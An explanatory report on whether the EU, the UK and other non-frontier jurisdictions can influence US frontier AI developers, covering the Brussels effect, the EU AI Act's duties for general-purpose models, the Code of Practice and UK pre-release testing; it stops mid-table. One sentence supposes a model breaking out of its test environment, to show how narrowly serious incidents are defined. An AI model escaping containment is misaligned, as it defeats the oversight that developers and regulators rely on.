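# Can countries without frontier AI developers influence the ones in the United States?

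## Who holds which means of influence

A few companies in the United States build most of the world's most capable AI models. People in almost every country use those models, which exposes those countries to risks such as AI helping with cyberattacks or weapons, or AI agents acting against their instructions. Governments outside the United States have therefore looked for ways to affect how the companies develop, test and release their models. The European Union has passed a law that applies to the companies, the United Kingdom runs an institute that tests their models, and other countries are writing their own rules. Observers disagree about how much these efforts affect the companies' decisions.

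### Where the companies are, and who can give them orders

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power, covers five of the leading ones in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026): OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). All five are American companies or parts of American companies, though Google DeepMind began in London and keeps a large research staff there. China also has strong developers. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly statistical report on AI, counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China.

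Computing power is at least as concentrated as the companies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent it from cloud companies, most of which are among those five. Stanford HAI reports that more AI researchers and developers live in the United States than in any other country, although the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, which gives Taiwan a role in the supply of hardware but no say over what a developer does with it.

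A government can license a business, inspect its premises, summon its directors and seize its assets, but for the most part only on its own territory. A state without a frontier developer can tax a foreign developer's local sales and fine it for breaking local law, but it cannot send inspectors to the places where the models are trained. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes such states as commonly having to govern models from companies they cannot license or tax. That description holds for the training of a model but slightly overstates the limits on these states overall.

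The US government has a power over the worldwide availability of American models that no authority in London or Brussels has in comparable form. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft that has not been peer reviewed, concludes that access to frontier models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days.

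American jurisdiction may extend to computing power on foreign soil. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, argues that potential US jurisdiction over the American companies operating such centres could be the country's second most far-reaching regulatory lever on AI development abroad, after export controls on chip technology. This power is not settled, however, as the review expects that the United States would have to negotiate such claims with the host countries.

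### Non-frontier jurisdictions and middle powers

A non-frontier jurisdiction is a state or bloc where no leading frontier developer is based, such as the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan or Brazil. "Middle power" is a looser term, and scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition. Here it means a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that is neither the United States nor China.

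Schwab and colleagues use a related term, "AI middle power", for jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have a market, regional influence or a body of regulation that gives them some leverage over how companies deploy models. Their sample of twenty includes Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Germany, Japan and the EU. France and Canada are harder to classify because Mistral AI and Cohere train and release general-purpose models there. Schwab and colleagues include both countries because, by outside estimates, neither company has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier models.

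### What "Brussels effect" means

A state can apply its law to companies based abroad if they sell or operate on its territory, which is called extraterritorial reach. The EU relies on this heavily, and the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "the Brussels effect" for its resulting power to regulate global markets on its own. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* attributes that power to the attraction of a market of 450 million consumers rather than to coercion.

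Writers use the phrase in several senses. Greenleaf's 2024 article *EU AI Act* distinguishes four, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides an example of each.

- Extraterritorial application: EU law itself places duties on companies outside the EU for actions that have effects inside it. The GDPR applies to a company anywhere in the world that handles personal data in order to offer goods or services to people in the EU.
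- Emulation by other legislatures: parliaments elsewhere write EU rules into their own statutes. Many countries outside the EU have adopted significant parts of the GDPR in this way.
- Adoption by companies: firms follow the EU standard in their worldwide operations although no law outside the EU requires it. Many multinationals took up GDPR-style practices everywhere because that was simpler than running a different privacy regime in each country.
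- International agreements and standards: EU rules enter a treaty or a technical standard, and other countries then carry them out. The Council of Europe, a body separate from the EU, revised its data protection convention in 2018 in step with the GDPR, and states outside Europe can join it.

Greenleaf calls adoption by companies the de facto effect, which is Bradford's main sense, and treats the other three as de jure, meaning they work through law. Most of the literature on AI defines both terms more narrowly. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) defines a de facto effect as a change in the products that companies offer outside the EU, and a de jure effect as EU influence on the regulation that other jurisdictions adopt. These narrower definitions are more useful here because they keep extraterritorial reach separate.

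A company that obeys an EU rule in Europe and ignores it elsewhere is evidence only of the law's extraterritorial reach. It may also resort to geofencing, which means withholding or altering a product in one territory only. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Brussels Times, shows how easily that reach can be mistaken for wider influence. It cites a study of almost 3,000 companies in which nearly half of those that mention the EU's AI Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU, and takes this as a sign that the law is spreading. But the Act already applies to many of those companies through their European business, so a mention of it in a corporate report is weak evidence that anything has changed outside the EU.

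### Three means and their holders

The EU most clearly holds the first means of influence, which is setting conditions on market access. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Act uses this term for a model that can perform a wide range of tasks and that others can build into many products. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that provide such models. Whether a developer accepts the conditions, leaves the market or makes a separate European version depends partly on the size of the market and the cost of each option. Other governments could in principle set their own conditions, but few have tried to regulate the models themselves. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped up to 30 July 2026, only the EU legally requires model developers to have their models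 evaluated.

Laws that others copy are a less direct instrument, because another legislature decides whether to use the EU's template. Siegmann and Anderljung give several reasons why it might: it expects the European text to be good, the EU promotes the text in international negotiations or links it to trade, or local companies already comply with the EU law and so would find the same rule at home less of a burden. The value of a copy depends on which legislature passes it. A copy in Chile would add another market with similar conditions, while one in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, would place both companies under similar duties set by a legislature with direct jurisdiction over them.

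Britain specialises in testing models before release. The government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI evaluates the capabilities of new models and the strength of their safeguards, but has no statutory right to access them. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* explains that developers give it access before deployment under voluntary agreements. They have some reason to do so, since few public bodies can match AISI's money and specialised staff.

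Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a division of the Department of Commerce that assesses the safety of new models. CAISI matters to foreign testers because it can work with them or take their place. The two institutes published a joint assessment of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. CAISI appears to be the weaker of the two. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at 10 million dollars a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, and reports that it has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and was recently asked to report informally to the White House. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

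### Three degrees of influence

"Influence" can mean anything from receiving a document to stopping a project, and much of the disagreement arises because people mean different degrees of it.

The least demanding means of influence is obtaining information, as when a developer hands over documents, reports an incident or lets outsiders test a model. In December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed its hardest cyberattack exercise, a simulated company network. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the exercise took five months to prepare and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, although without human defenders or the usual safeguards. The British government learned something important, but the result did not oblige OpenAI to act. Schwab and colleagues likewise found that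 governments had set up nearly all the evaluation bodies in their sample without the power to act on their findings.

More is at stake when a government gets a developer to change a product or its release. The developer can leave the underlying model unchanged and still add a filter that blocks dangerous requests, postpone a launch, keep a model out of one territory, or choose a restricted release, in which only approved organisations may use it.

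The most demanding degree of influence is to change how a company trains a model, or whether it builds the model at all. Some risks cannot be addressed well in any other way. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the training data and on safety tuning, the later stage of training that shapes how the model responds, and the result carries over to every product built on the model. A rule that affects only the documentation, or only the version sold in Europe, would leave that capability in place elsewhere.

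Success at one degree of influence is weak evidence that a country will succeed at the next. Developers have often given testers information, which takes some staff time and means giving up some confidentiality, but a change to training can take months and affect every customer in the world.

### The four questions that divide the views

The influence of a country's laws on foreign developers depends largely on whether companies change their conduct everywhere or only where a law requires it. Schwab and colleagues report two opposed arguments. The first is that a developer can sell the same trained model in every market and give the full set of risk documents only to its European customers, so two tiers of compliance cost very little. The second is that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary text through which developers can show that they comply with the AI Act, apply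 to the model itself, and a separate model for each market would be too expensive. The first argument may be right about documentation duties and the second about safety measures.

A second disagreement is over whether legislators elsewhere copy the EU's AI Act. Siegmann and Anderljung, writing two years before the EU adopted the Act, thought other jurisdictions would probably copy parts of it. The count by Schwab and colleagues is harder to interpret, because sixteen of their twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas they examined (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22% of all the provisions are in binding law.

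The EU's influence also depends on whether the European Commission will enforce EU rules against American companies. The Commission has had enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Anton Leicht, a critic of middle-power regulation whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, regards enforcement against frontier developers as politically fragile. If he is right, the size of the European market gives the EU much less influence than the text of the law suggests.

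Washington may be able to cut off access. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report that a British official confirmed to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an American official giving the reason that "they're American companies". In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would be able to test leading models before release, which NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes as a reversal of the American policy. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

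## The view that the European market can change models everywhere

The most hopeful account of European influence relies on the de facto Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules to the products they sell elsewhere. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU spreads its standards this way without international institutions or the cooperation of other nations, and that other states can do little to prevent it. If the same happened with AI, an EU rule would change the models people use in Texas and Nairobi, even without Washington's consent.

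EU policy has already changed how some companies treat users elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung cite research from 2019 in which 58% of popular websites gave American users two GDPR rights, to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere, although the GDPR exists to protect people in the EU. Google and Facebook applied the EU's code of conduct on hate speech worldwide. But EU rules do not always spread. The EU's rules on chemicals spread through a globalised industry, while its rules on metals did not, because most metal companies sold only within their own region.

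### Bradford's five conditions and a frontier model

*The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) lists five conditions a jurisdiction must meet for its rules to change products worldwide. It needs a large and fairly uniform consumer market, institutions with the capacity to regulate, and the political will to write strict rules. The rules must also apply to targets that cannot move away, and to products that are costly to split into versions for different markets. Bradford thought only the EU met all five.

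The size of the market determines how much a company would lose by leaving. No rigorous figure exists for AI, so Siegmann and Anderljung approximated Europe's share of the world market in three ways: its share of AI spending in 2021 (about 20%), of software (22%) and of world GDP (15%). They settled on at least 15%, although their paper's conclusion gives a range of 5 to 20%. These figures predate ChatGPT, but even a tenth of the world market would be a lot for a frontier developer to give up. The market is also fairly uniform, because the draft Act they studied barred member states from adding stricter rules.

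Regulatory capacity covers expertise, clear responsibilities and the ability to punish violations. Siegmann and Anderljung had more confidence in the EU's legal powers than in its staffing. The Commission expected each member state to hire between 1 and 25 extra people to enforce the Act. The draft also required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which is nearly impossible for any large dataset. The final Act improved the position somewhat for general-purpose models by making a single body, the AI Office, responsible for overseeing their providers.

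European rules can change conduct abroad only if they are stricter than the rules there in at least one respect. The EU appears to meet this condition for frontier models. Of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the EU makes evaluation compulsory, and Bradford (2025) describes an American retreat from AI governance that leaves Europe more room to set rules. But where California's law on frontier models already requires the same thing as the EU's, nobody can credit the EU with the change in conduct.

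Bradford contrasts capital, which can move away from regulation, with consumers, who generally cannot. A bank can shift money out of a jurisdiction with burdensome rules, but Europeans will not move abroad to use a different chatbot. Developers cannot escape the Act by moving their offices or data centres either, because it applies extraterritorially. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that the Act covers models whose outputs people use in the EU. Business customers are a little more mobile. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that a manufacturer might build its next factory outside the EU if AI rules made machinery there too expensive, though they doubt that many existing factories would move.

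The worldwide effect depends most on what it costs a company to make separate versions of its product for different markets. Bradford gives several reasons why a company might be unable or unwilling to do so.

- Legal: some transactions are global by nature. Two companies cannot merge in America and remain separate in Europe.
- Technical: the company cannot easily separate its services by market, as when it designs a product around one privacy standard.
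- Economic: separate versions are possible, but the company would lose the savings from producing at scale.
- Reputational: the company wants a uniform brand, or does not want to tell some customers that it protects them less than Europeans.

The legal reason is weak for AI models, since a developer can release one in some countries and not in others. The economic reason is much stronger. Training a frontier model is very expensive and serving one more customer is cheap, so a company has good reason to train one model and sell it everywhere. But it can also put different filters, instructions and interfaces around that model in each country. The trained model therefore meets the condition, but these additions mostly don't.

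Siegmann and Anderljung call this the difference between early and late forking, based on when in production the two versions separate. A rule about training data forces an early fork and may require a company to train a second model. A rule that chatbots must identify themselves as machines allows a late fork, because the company only has to add a line of text for European users. Tesla forked its driver assistance system late. After the rules changed in Europe, it used a software update to remove functions from cars there and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

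### What Siegmann and Anderljung forecast in 2022

Their paper applied this reasoning to the Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act. In their account, the de facto effect depends on whether a company chooses to stay in the EU and then whether it chooses to sell its EU-compliant product elsewhere, while the de jure effect depends on a foreign legislature.

One effect could plausibly lead to the other, because a multinational that already follows the EU rule everywhere has a reason to lobby for laws that bind its local rivals too. But Siegmann and Anderljung knew of only one EU scheme that had spread into foreign law this way, a voluntary one for environmental management.

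They thought that companies would apply some parts of the draft abroad and not others:

| Part of the draft Act | Would companies apply it abroad? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices, machinery and other products under existing safety law | Likely | In medical devices especially, makers sell one product worldwide and repeating safety studies is expensive |
| Tools for hiring and managing workers | Plausible | Depends on whether buyers see compliance as a mark of quality |
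| Biometric identification and legal software | Perhaps | Sellers of contentious products need to build trust |
| Credit scoring, policing, border control | Unlikely | These markets are national or regional |
| Notices that a person is dealing with AI | A modest chance | The change is cheap, but just as cheap to confine to Europe |
| Prohibited practices | Mostly unlikely | A company can simply withdraw the product from Europe |
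| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Depends on the final law and on whether compliance changes training |

Most of the confident predictions concerned "high-risk" systems, the draft's term for AI in sensitive uses such as medicine and recruitment. The Commission estimated that these made up 5 to 15% of the AI systems on the EU market. For these systems, Siegmann and Anderljung expected duties on documentation, risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to spread most easily, because a company can do much of the work once and reuse it. They were less sure about the rules on training data. A company that followed those rules only in Europe would have to split its product early in development, which favours one worldwide version. But if regulators read the rules as requiring European data, companies would have to build regional versions anyway.

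The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2027–2028, as *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) notes, and the earliest now apply from December 2027. Much of the forecast is therefore untested, and the high-risk rules are not yet evidence for or against the Brussels effect. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, written soon after the EU adopted the Act, also judged it too early for an empirical verdict and assessed only how likely the effect was.

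The duties on general-purpose models took effect first, in August 2025. Developers must produce technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, and developers of the few most capable models have further duties. The original draft had no provisions on general-purpose models, and EU governments were still debating whether to cover them when Siegmann and Anderljung were writing. One proposal would have exempted a general-purpose model unless its developer intended it for a high-risk use, while a later one would have applied some of the high-risk duties to such models.

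The forecast was thus most tentative about the category that matters most for frontier developers. Siegmann and Anderljung made it depend on how large the market for high-risk uses became, whether the Act would cover general-purpose models, and whether compliance would require changes as early as training. The Act now covers those models. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines prohibited customers from using GPT-3 to decide who got credit, jobs or housing, and the paper suggested that developers might avoid the high-risk rules by banning such uses. Banning uses does not exempt developers from duties that attach to the model itself. Whether compliance requires changes to training is still an open question, and the answer probably differs from one duty to another.

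### How a company would choose: an illustration

In Siegmann and Anderljung's model, a company applies the European rule outside the EU when it would make more profit there from its EU-compliant product than from a non-compliant one. The compliant product earns whatever non-EU customers will pay for it, minus any compliance costs that grow with the number of users. A non-compliant product may earn more per customer, but the company then has to maintain two products, work out which customers are European, and prepare separate evidence for other regulators.

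A simplified version makes the logic easier to follow. Suppose a new EU rule leaves a developer with three options:

- Leave the EU and lose the profit it makes there, R.
- Make a separate EU version, which costs C for compliance plus D for duplication.
- Comply everywhere, which costs C plus L, the loss from applying the rule where no law requires it.

The company complies everywhere if L < D and C + L < R. The example below uses invented numbers, in billions of euros, with R = 8, C = 0.1 and L = 0.3.

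| | Cost of leaving (R) | Cost of a separate version (C + D) | Cost of complying everywhere (C + L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on training (D = 1) | 8 | 1.1 | **0.4** |
| Rule on a feature that the company can switch off (D = 0.02) | 8 | **0.12** | 0.4 |

The rule on training spreads to the rest of the world and the rule on the feature stays in Europe, although the EU market is equally large in both cases. R could fall from 8 to 1 without changing either decision. A large market is enough to make the company comply in Europe, but its decision elsewhere depends on whether L is smaller than D.

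Both quantities can rise or fall. Siegmann and Anderljung reported that the computing power used to train leading models had doubled about every six months since 2010, so the cost of training a second model has probably risen a great deal since they wrote. That increase favours the worldwide effect. But L would rise too if a European rule made the model noticeably less useful. If L were 1.5 in the illustration, the company would train a separate European model. L can also be negative, when customers elsewhere value compliance. For example, the CE mark, which certifies that a product meets EU safety rules, serves as a sign of quality in Australia and New Zealand.

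A rule about what a model does may not require the company to change how it trains the model, which is a problem for the optimistic view. If the regulator accepts a filter on the finished model, D is small and the company can use the filter in Europe alone. Siegmann and Anderljung regarded this as largely an empirical question about how far adjustments after training can shape a model's behaviour. Regulators also have some control over whether a filter is enough, since they can ask for evidence about the underlying model.

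Rules on testing work somewhat differently, because a developer that tests a model for European regulators learns about the same model that it sells to everyone else. Siegmann and Anderljung write that it may then feel compelled to fix a fault worldwide, partly because an American court could find that it had good reason to know the fault also existed in the United States. They add that the same worry could lead some companies to separate their products and risk teams by region. That would be hard for a frontier developer that trains one model for all its markets. Testing rules may be the most promising way for a European requirement to change the model itself, although this depends on the tests finding something the developer did not already know.

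### Documentation that other regulators can accept

Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, makes a more modest case for European influence. He expects it to come more through paperwork than prohibitions. Under the Code of Practice, developers of the most capable models prepare a report for the AI Office on how they tested each model and assessed its risks. A developer can write this report for Europe alone or in a form that regulators elsewhere can also use. If one shared report costs less than a separate one for each country, the European format will spread even where no legislature adopts it.

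Christoph describes three linked duties. Evaluations produce claims about what a model can do, documentation lets other people check those claims, and reports of serious incidents show what the evaluations missed. For this to work across borders, a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra has to be able to judge a test that it did not commission. He therefore wants every report to include a standard summary: which version of the model the evaluators tested, what access they had, how they tried to draw out its capabilities, which statistical tests they used and which hazards they covered. Regulators would have to agree on what an evaluation report must contain, but not on how safe a model must be.

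In the illustration, acceptance by other regulators reduces L and could make it negative, because the company would avoid writing several different files. The argument is strong because such acceptance requires little of anyone. A developer already has to do the work for Europe, and a smaller country gets an assessment it might not have been able to afford.

Christoph acknowledges three obstacles: evaluation methods are changing faster than the standards for comparing results, there are few qualified outside evaluators, and the criteria for a serious incident are still partly undefined. He also limits the argument mainly to countries that import AI. A government that wants its own AI industry may prefer its own system of checks, even at a higher cost, because running one builds expertise at home.

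Legal recognition is another obstacle. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) compares the AI Act with an international management standard and a voluntary American framework, and finds that a company can reuse much of its evidence across all three. But following the other two does not establish compliance with the Act. Only European standards adopted for that purpose will create a legal presumption of compliance. Companies are likely to face the same problem outside Europe. A Canadian regulator, for example, can read a file prepared for the AI Act but may lack the power to accept it in place of one prepared under Canadian rules.

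Even if these obstacles disappeared, only information would spread, and a government or a customer would have to act on it before any model changed.

### A large market with a reluctant regulator

All of these arguments assume that a company will be penalized if it ignores the rules. The developer in the illustration has a fourth option, which is to ignore the rule on training and keep selling in Europe. Complying everywhere would cost it 0.4 billion euros. If the penalty were exclusion from the EU, at a cost of 8 billion, ignoring the rule would pay only if the company put the chance of exclusion below 5%. If the worst it expected were a fine of 0.5 billion, ignoring the rule would pay at any chance of a fine below 80%. The size of the market influences companies mainly through the threat of exclusion, and a company that does not believe the threat will consider only the likely fine.

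Bradford calls regulatory power a "conscious choice" and cites the United States as a country with a large market that did not make that choice. For decades, the US had the consumers and institutions to set strict worldwide standards but lacked the political will. Under Bradford's theory, the EU could end up in a similar position if it kept strict rules on paper but lost the will to apply them.

Shutting a developer out of the European market would also hurt Europeans, which makes the threat less credible. *An export-control order in June exposed the real problem*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Europe is too dependent on American technology to discipline its suppliers. It says that three American companies hold roughly 70% of the European cloud market and that Europe spends an estimated 264 billion euros a year on American technology. Those figures describe dependence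 on the whole American technology industry. Losing one AI developer would do far less damage if its competitors stayed, so the threat is more believable against a single company than against all of them at once.

The EU's record under its privacy law, the GDPR, shows that it will fine American companies, though slowly. Luxembourg's data protection authority fined Amazon 746 million euros in 2021. Yet Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding from that year that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland, where several American companies have their European headquarters, remained unresolved. Total GDPR fines had reached 6 billion euros by 2026, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank. But CEPA finds it unclear how vigorously the EU will enforce its rules for large technology companies now that its priority is to make the European economy more competitive.

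The delay to the high-risk duties is a further reason for doubt. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* argues that the delay had causes besides companies' unreadiness for the rules. It cites a Reuters report that the Commission proposed the delay after large technology companies objected, and notes that the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had linked tariff relief to changes in European digital rules. It also finds that the pressure had support inside the Commission and among member states. The delay therefore does not prove that Washington can dictate European law, but it does suggest that a government or company that dislikes a European rule may do better to persuade the EU to postpone it than to choose any of the options in the illustration. Bradford urged Europe in August 2025 not to give up its leading role "out of appeasement or misplaced fear", which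 would have been unnecessary if the size of the market were enough to secure that role.

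## What EU law can demand of a frontier developer

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules on general-purpose models or restrict the sale of its model in Europe. The rules mostly require developers to examine their models, keep records and tell the Commission about problems. A developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model, and the Act sets no fixed limit on how capable or risky a model may be.

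### When a foreign developer falls under the Act

Under Article 2, the Act applies to foreign developers only if they place a model on the EU market (online edition of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI). *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the relevant definitions. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, so a free chatbot counts.

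The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a product built around a model. Providers and users of a system who are based outside the EU can fall under the Act merely because people in the EU use the system's output. As worded, Article 2 applies this rule only to systems, although *Regulating AI Agents* applies it to models as well. If a bank in New York uses an AI system to write reports for clients in Paris, the rules on systems may apply to the bank. The clients' use of those reports would not by itself subject the developer of the underlying model to the rules for model providers.

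Under Article 2, the Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, to models built solely for scientific research, or to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and was trained with more than 10^23 computing operations. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact.

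Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 operations in total. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second would pass this threshold in about 29 days if the developer used 40% of their capacity. The threshold is a tenth of the 10^26 operations in California's law on frontier models, so the EU's stricter duties can apply to models that California's law does not cover.

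Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and the Act allows for errors in both directions. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria include the number of users and the model's access to tools, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of Parliament, and according to its website, the current figure is under review.

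The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The second date can fall well before training ends. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the relevant part of the Act's preamble, explains that developers plan training carefully and allocate computing power in advance. A company that has reserved enough chips for a run of 3 × 10^25 operations should therefore know beforehand that the run will pass 10^25.

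The Commission learns through notification that a powerful model is coming, which most governments have no legal right to know. But the developer can keep training while the Commission considers its arguments, and Article 52 does not require it to wait for an answer before releasing the model. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative once it finds out.

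### What every provider owes

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives all providers of general-purpose models four basic duties, three of which are to share information. Providers must give regulators, on request, technical documentation of how they trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. Companies that build products on the model get separate information about its capabilities and limits. The public gets a summary of the training content, written on a template from the AI Office.

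The remaining duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify works whose owners have reserved their rights against text and data mining, and to respect those reservations. Of the basic duties, this is the most likely to affect training, because a developer has to leave protected works out of the data before training starts, whereas it can write documentation after the model is finished. A developer that wanted a separate policy for Europe would therefore have to split off a European model before training.

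Developers that publish a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) under a free and open licence do not have to prepare the first two sets of documents, unless the model has systemic risk.

A developer based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market. The Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 54 sets out the representative's tasks:

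- check that the developer has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties
- keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release
- supply information to the AI Office and cooperate with it when it gives reasons for asking
- end the arrangement if there is reason to think that the developer is breaking its obligations, and tell the AI Office why.

Through the last task, the Commission may receive warnings from someone who has seen the files. But the developer chooses the representative, which weakens the check. The representative also gives the Commission a contact in Europe, but the Commission can't punish the representative in the developer's place, because the fines for breaking these rules fall on providers.

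### The extra duties for the most capable models

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* lists four further duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

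These are the duties that could change a model, or at least how a company releases it, but the Act leaves much of their content open. Evaluations must reflect the "state of the art", cybersecurity must be "adequate", and reports must arrive "without undue delay". Article 55 gives no number for any of these terms, and it does not set the level of risk at which a developer must stop. If tests show that a new model gives moderately skilled hackers noticeable help, the developer initially decides whether this is a systemic risk, whether a filter reduces it enough, and whether to release the model. The AI Office may disagree, but it would usually do so after people had started using the model.

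The vagueness is reasonable, because a law that prescribed particular tests in 2024 would already be out of date. But it also means that to prove a breach, a regulator has to show what the state of the art was and how the developer fell short of it, probably against a company with more experts than it has.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a model broke out of its test environment without causing any of these, the escape would probably not meet the definition, although safety researchers would want to know about it.

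The duties apply at different times:

| Stage | What the Act requires of a foreign developer |
|---|---|
| Planning and training | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold |
| Before release in the EU | Appoint a representative, whose tasks include checking the documentation and the developer's compliance |
| From release onwards | Keep documentation up to date, give information to companies building on the model, publish the training summary, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents, answer the Commission's requests |

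Only one of these duties, appointing a representative, has an explicit deadline before release. In practice, a developer needs to have done much of the other work by then too, because the representative has to verify it and the duties apply as soon as the model is on the market. Article 55 also covers risks that stem from a model's development, so the assessment of a released model has to cover what happened during development.

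### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice sets out more specific procedures for meeting these open-ended duties. Its Transparency chapter includes a form on which developers can record the required documentation, and its Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy. The Safety and Security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk.

Independent experts led the drafting, which took nine months. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists among its chairs the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Markus Anderljung, co-author of the 2022 forecast about the Act's worldwide effects, was a vice-chair.

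CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as the most extensive of the three and says it sets out processes and measures for each of the four duties in Article 55. A developer that follows the chapter has agreed procedures for evaluating a model, assessing and reducing the risks, reporting incidents, and securing the model digitally and physically. The developer also prepares the report for the AI Office on which Christoph bases his hopes for a shared international format. That report improves on the Act's basic rule, under which the Commission sees technical documentation only on request.

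The Code lets a developer rely on its own judgement rather than the Commission's. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes alongside the chapter, the Code's chairs present it as one way of complying with the Act. A developer may use other methods if it can show that they are adequate. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which consists of one representative from each member state, have confirmed that the Code adequately covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

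The Act reserves its "presumption of conformity" for companies that follow harmonised European standards, which means regulators will assume those companies comply. These are formal technical standards written at the Commission's request. CSET says that signatories of the Code enjoy this presumption too, but until such standards exist, the Act only lets a company "rely on" the Code to demonstrate compliance. Relying on the Code should spare a signatory most arguments about whether its method is acceptable, but the Commission can still find that it applied the method badly.

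### Who signed and what refusal changes

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Anthropic has also signed. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. Accexible, the first name on an earlier version of the list, is no longer on it. It is unclear why the list is shorter.

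The five leading American developers have responded in three ways:

| Developer | Position on the Code |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed the whole Code |
| xAI | Signed only the Safety and Security chapter |
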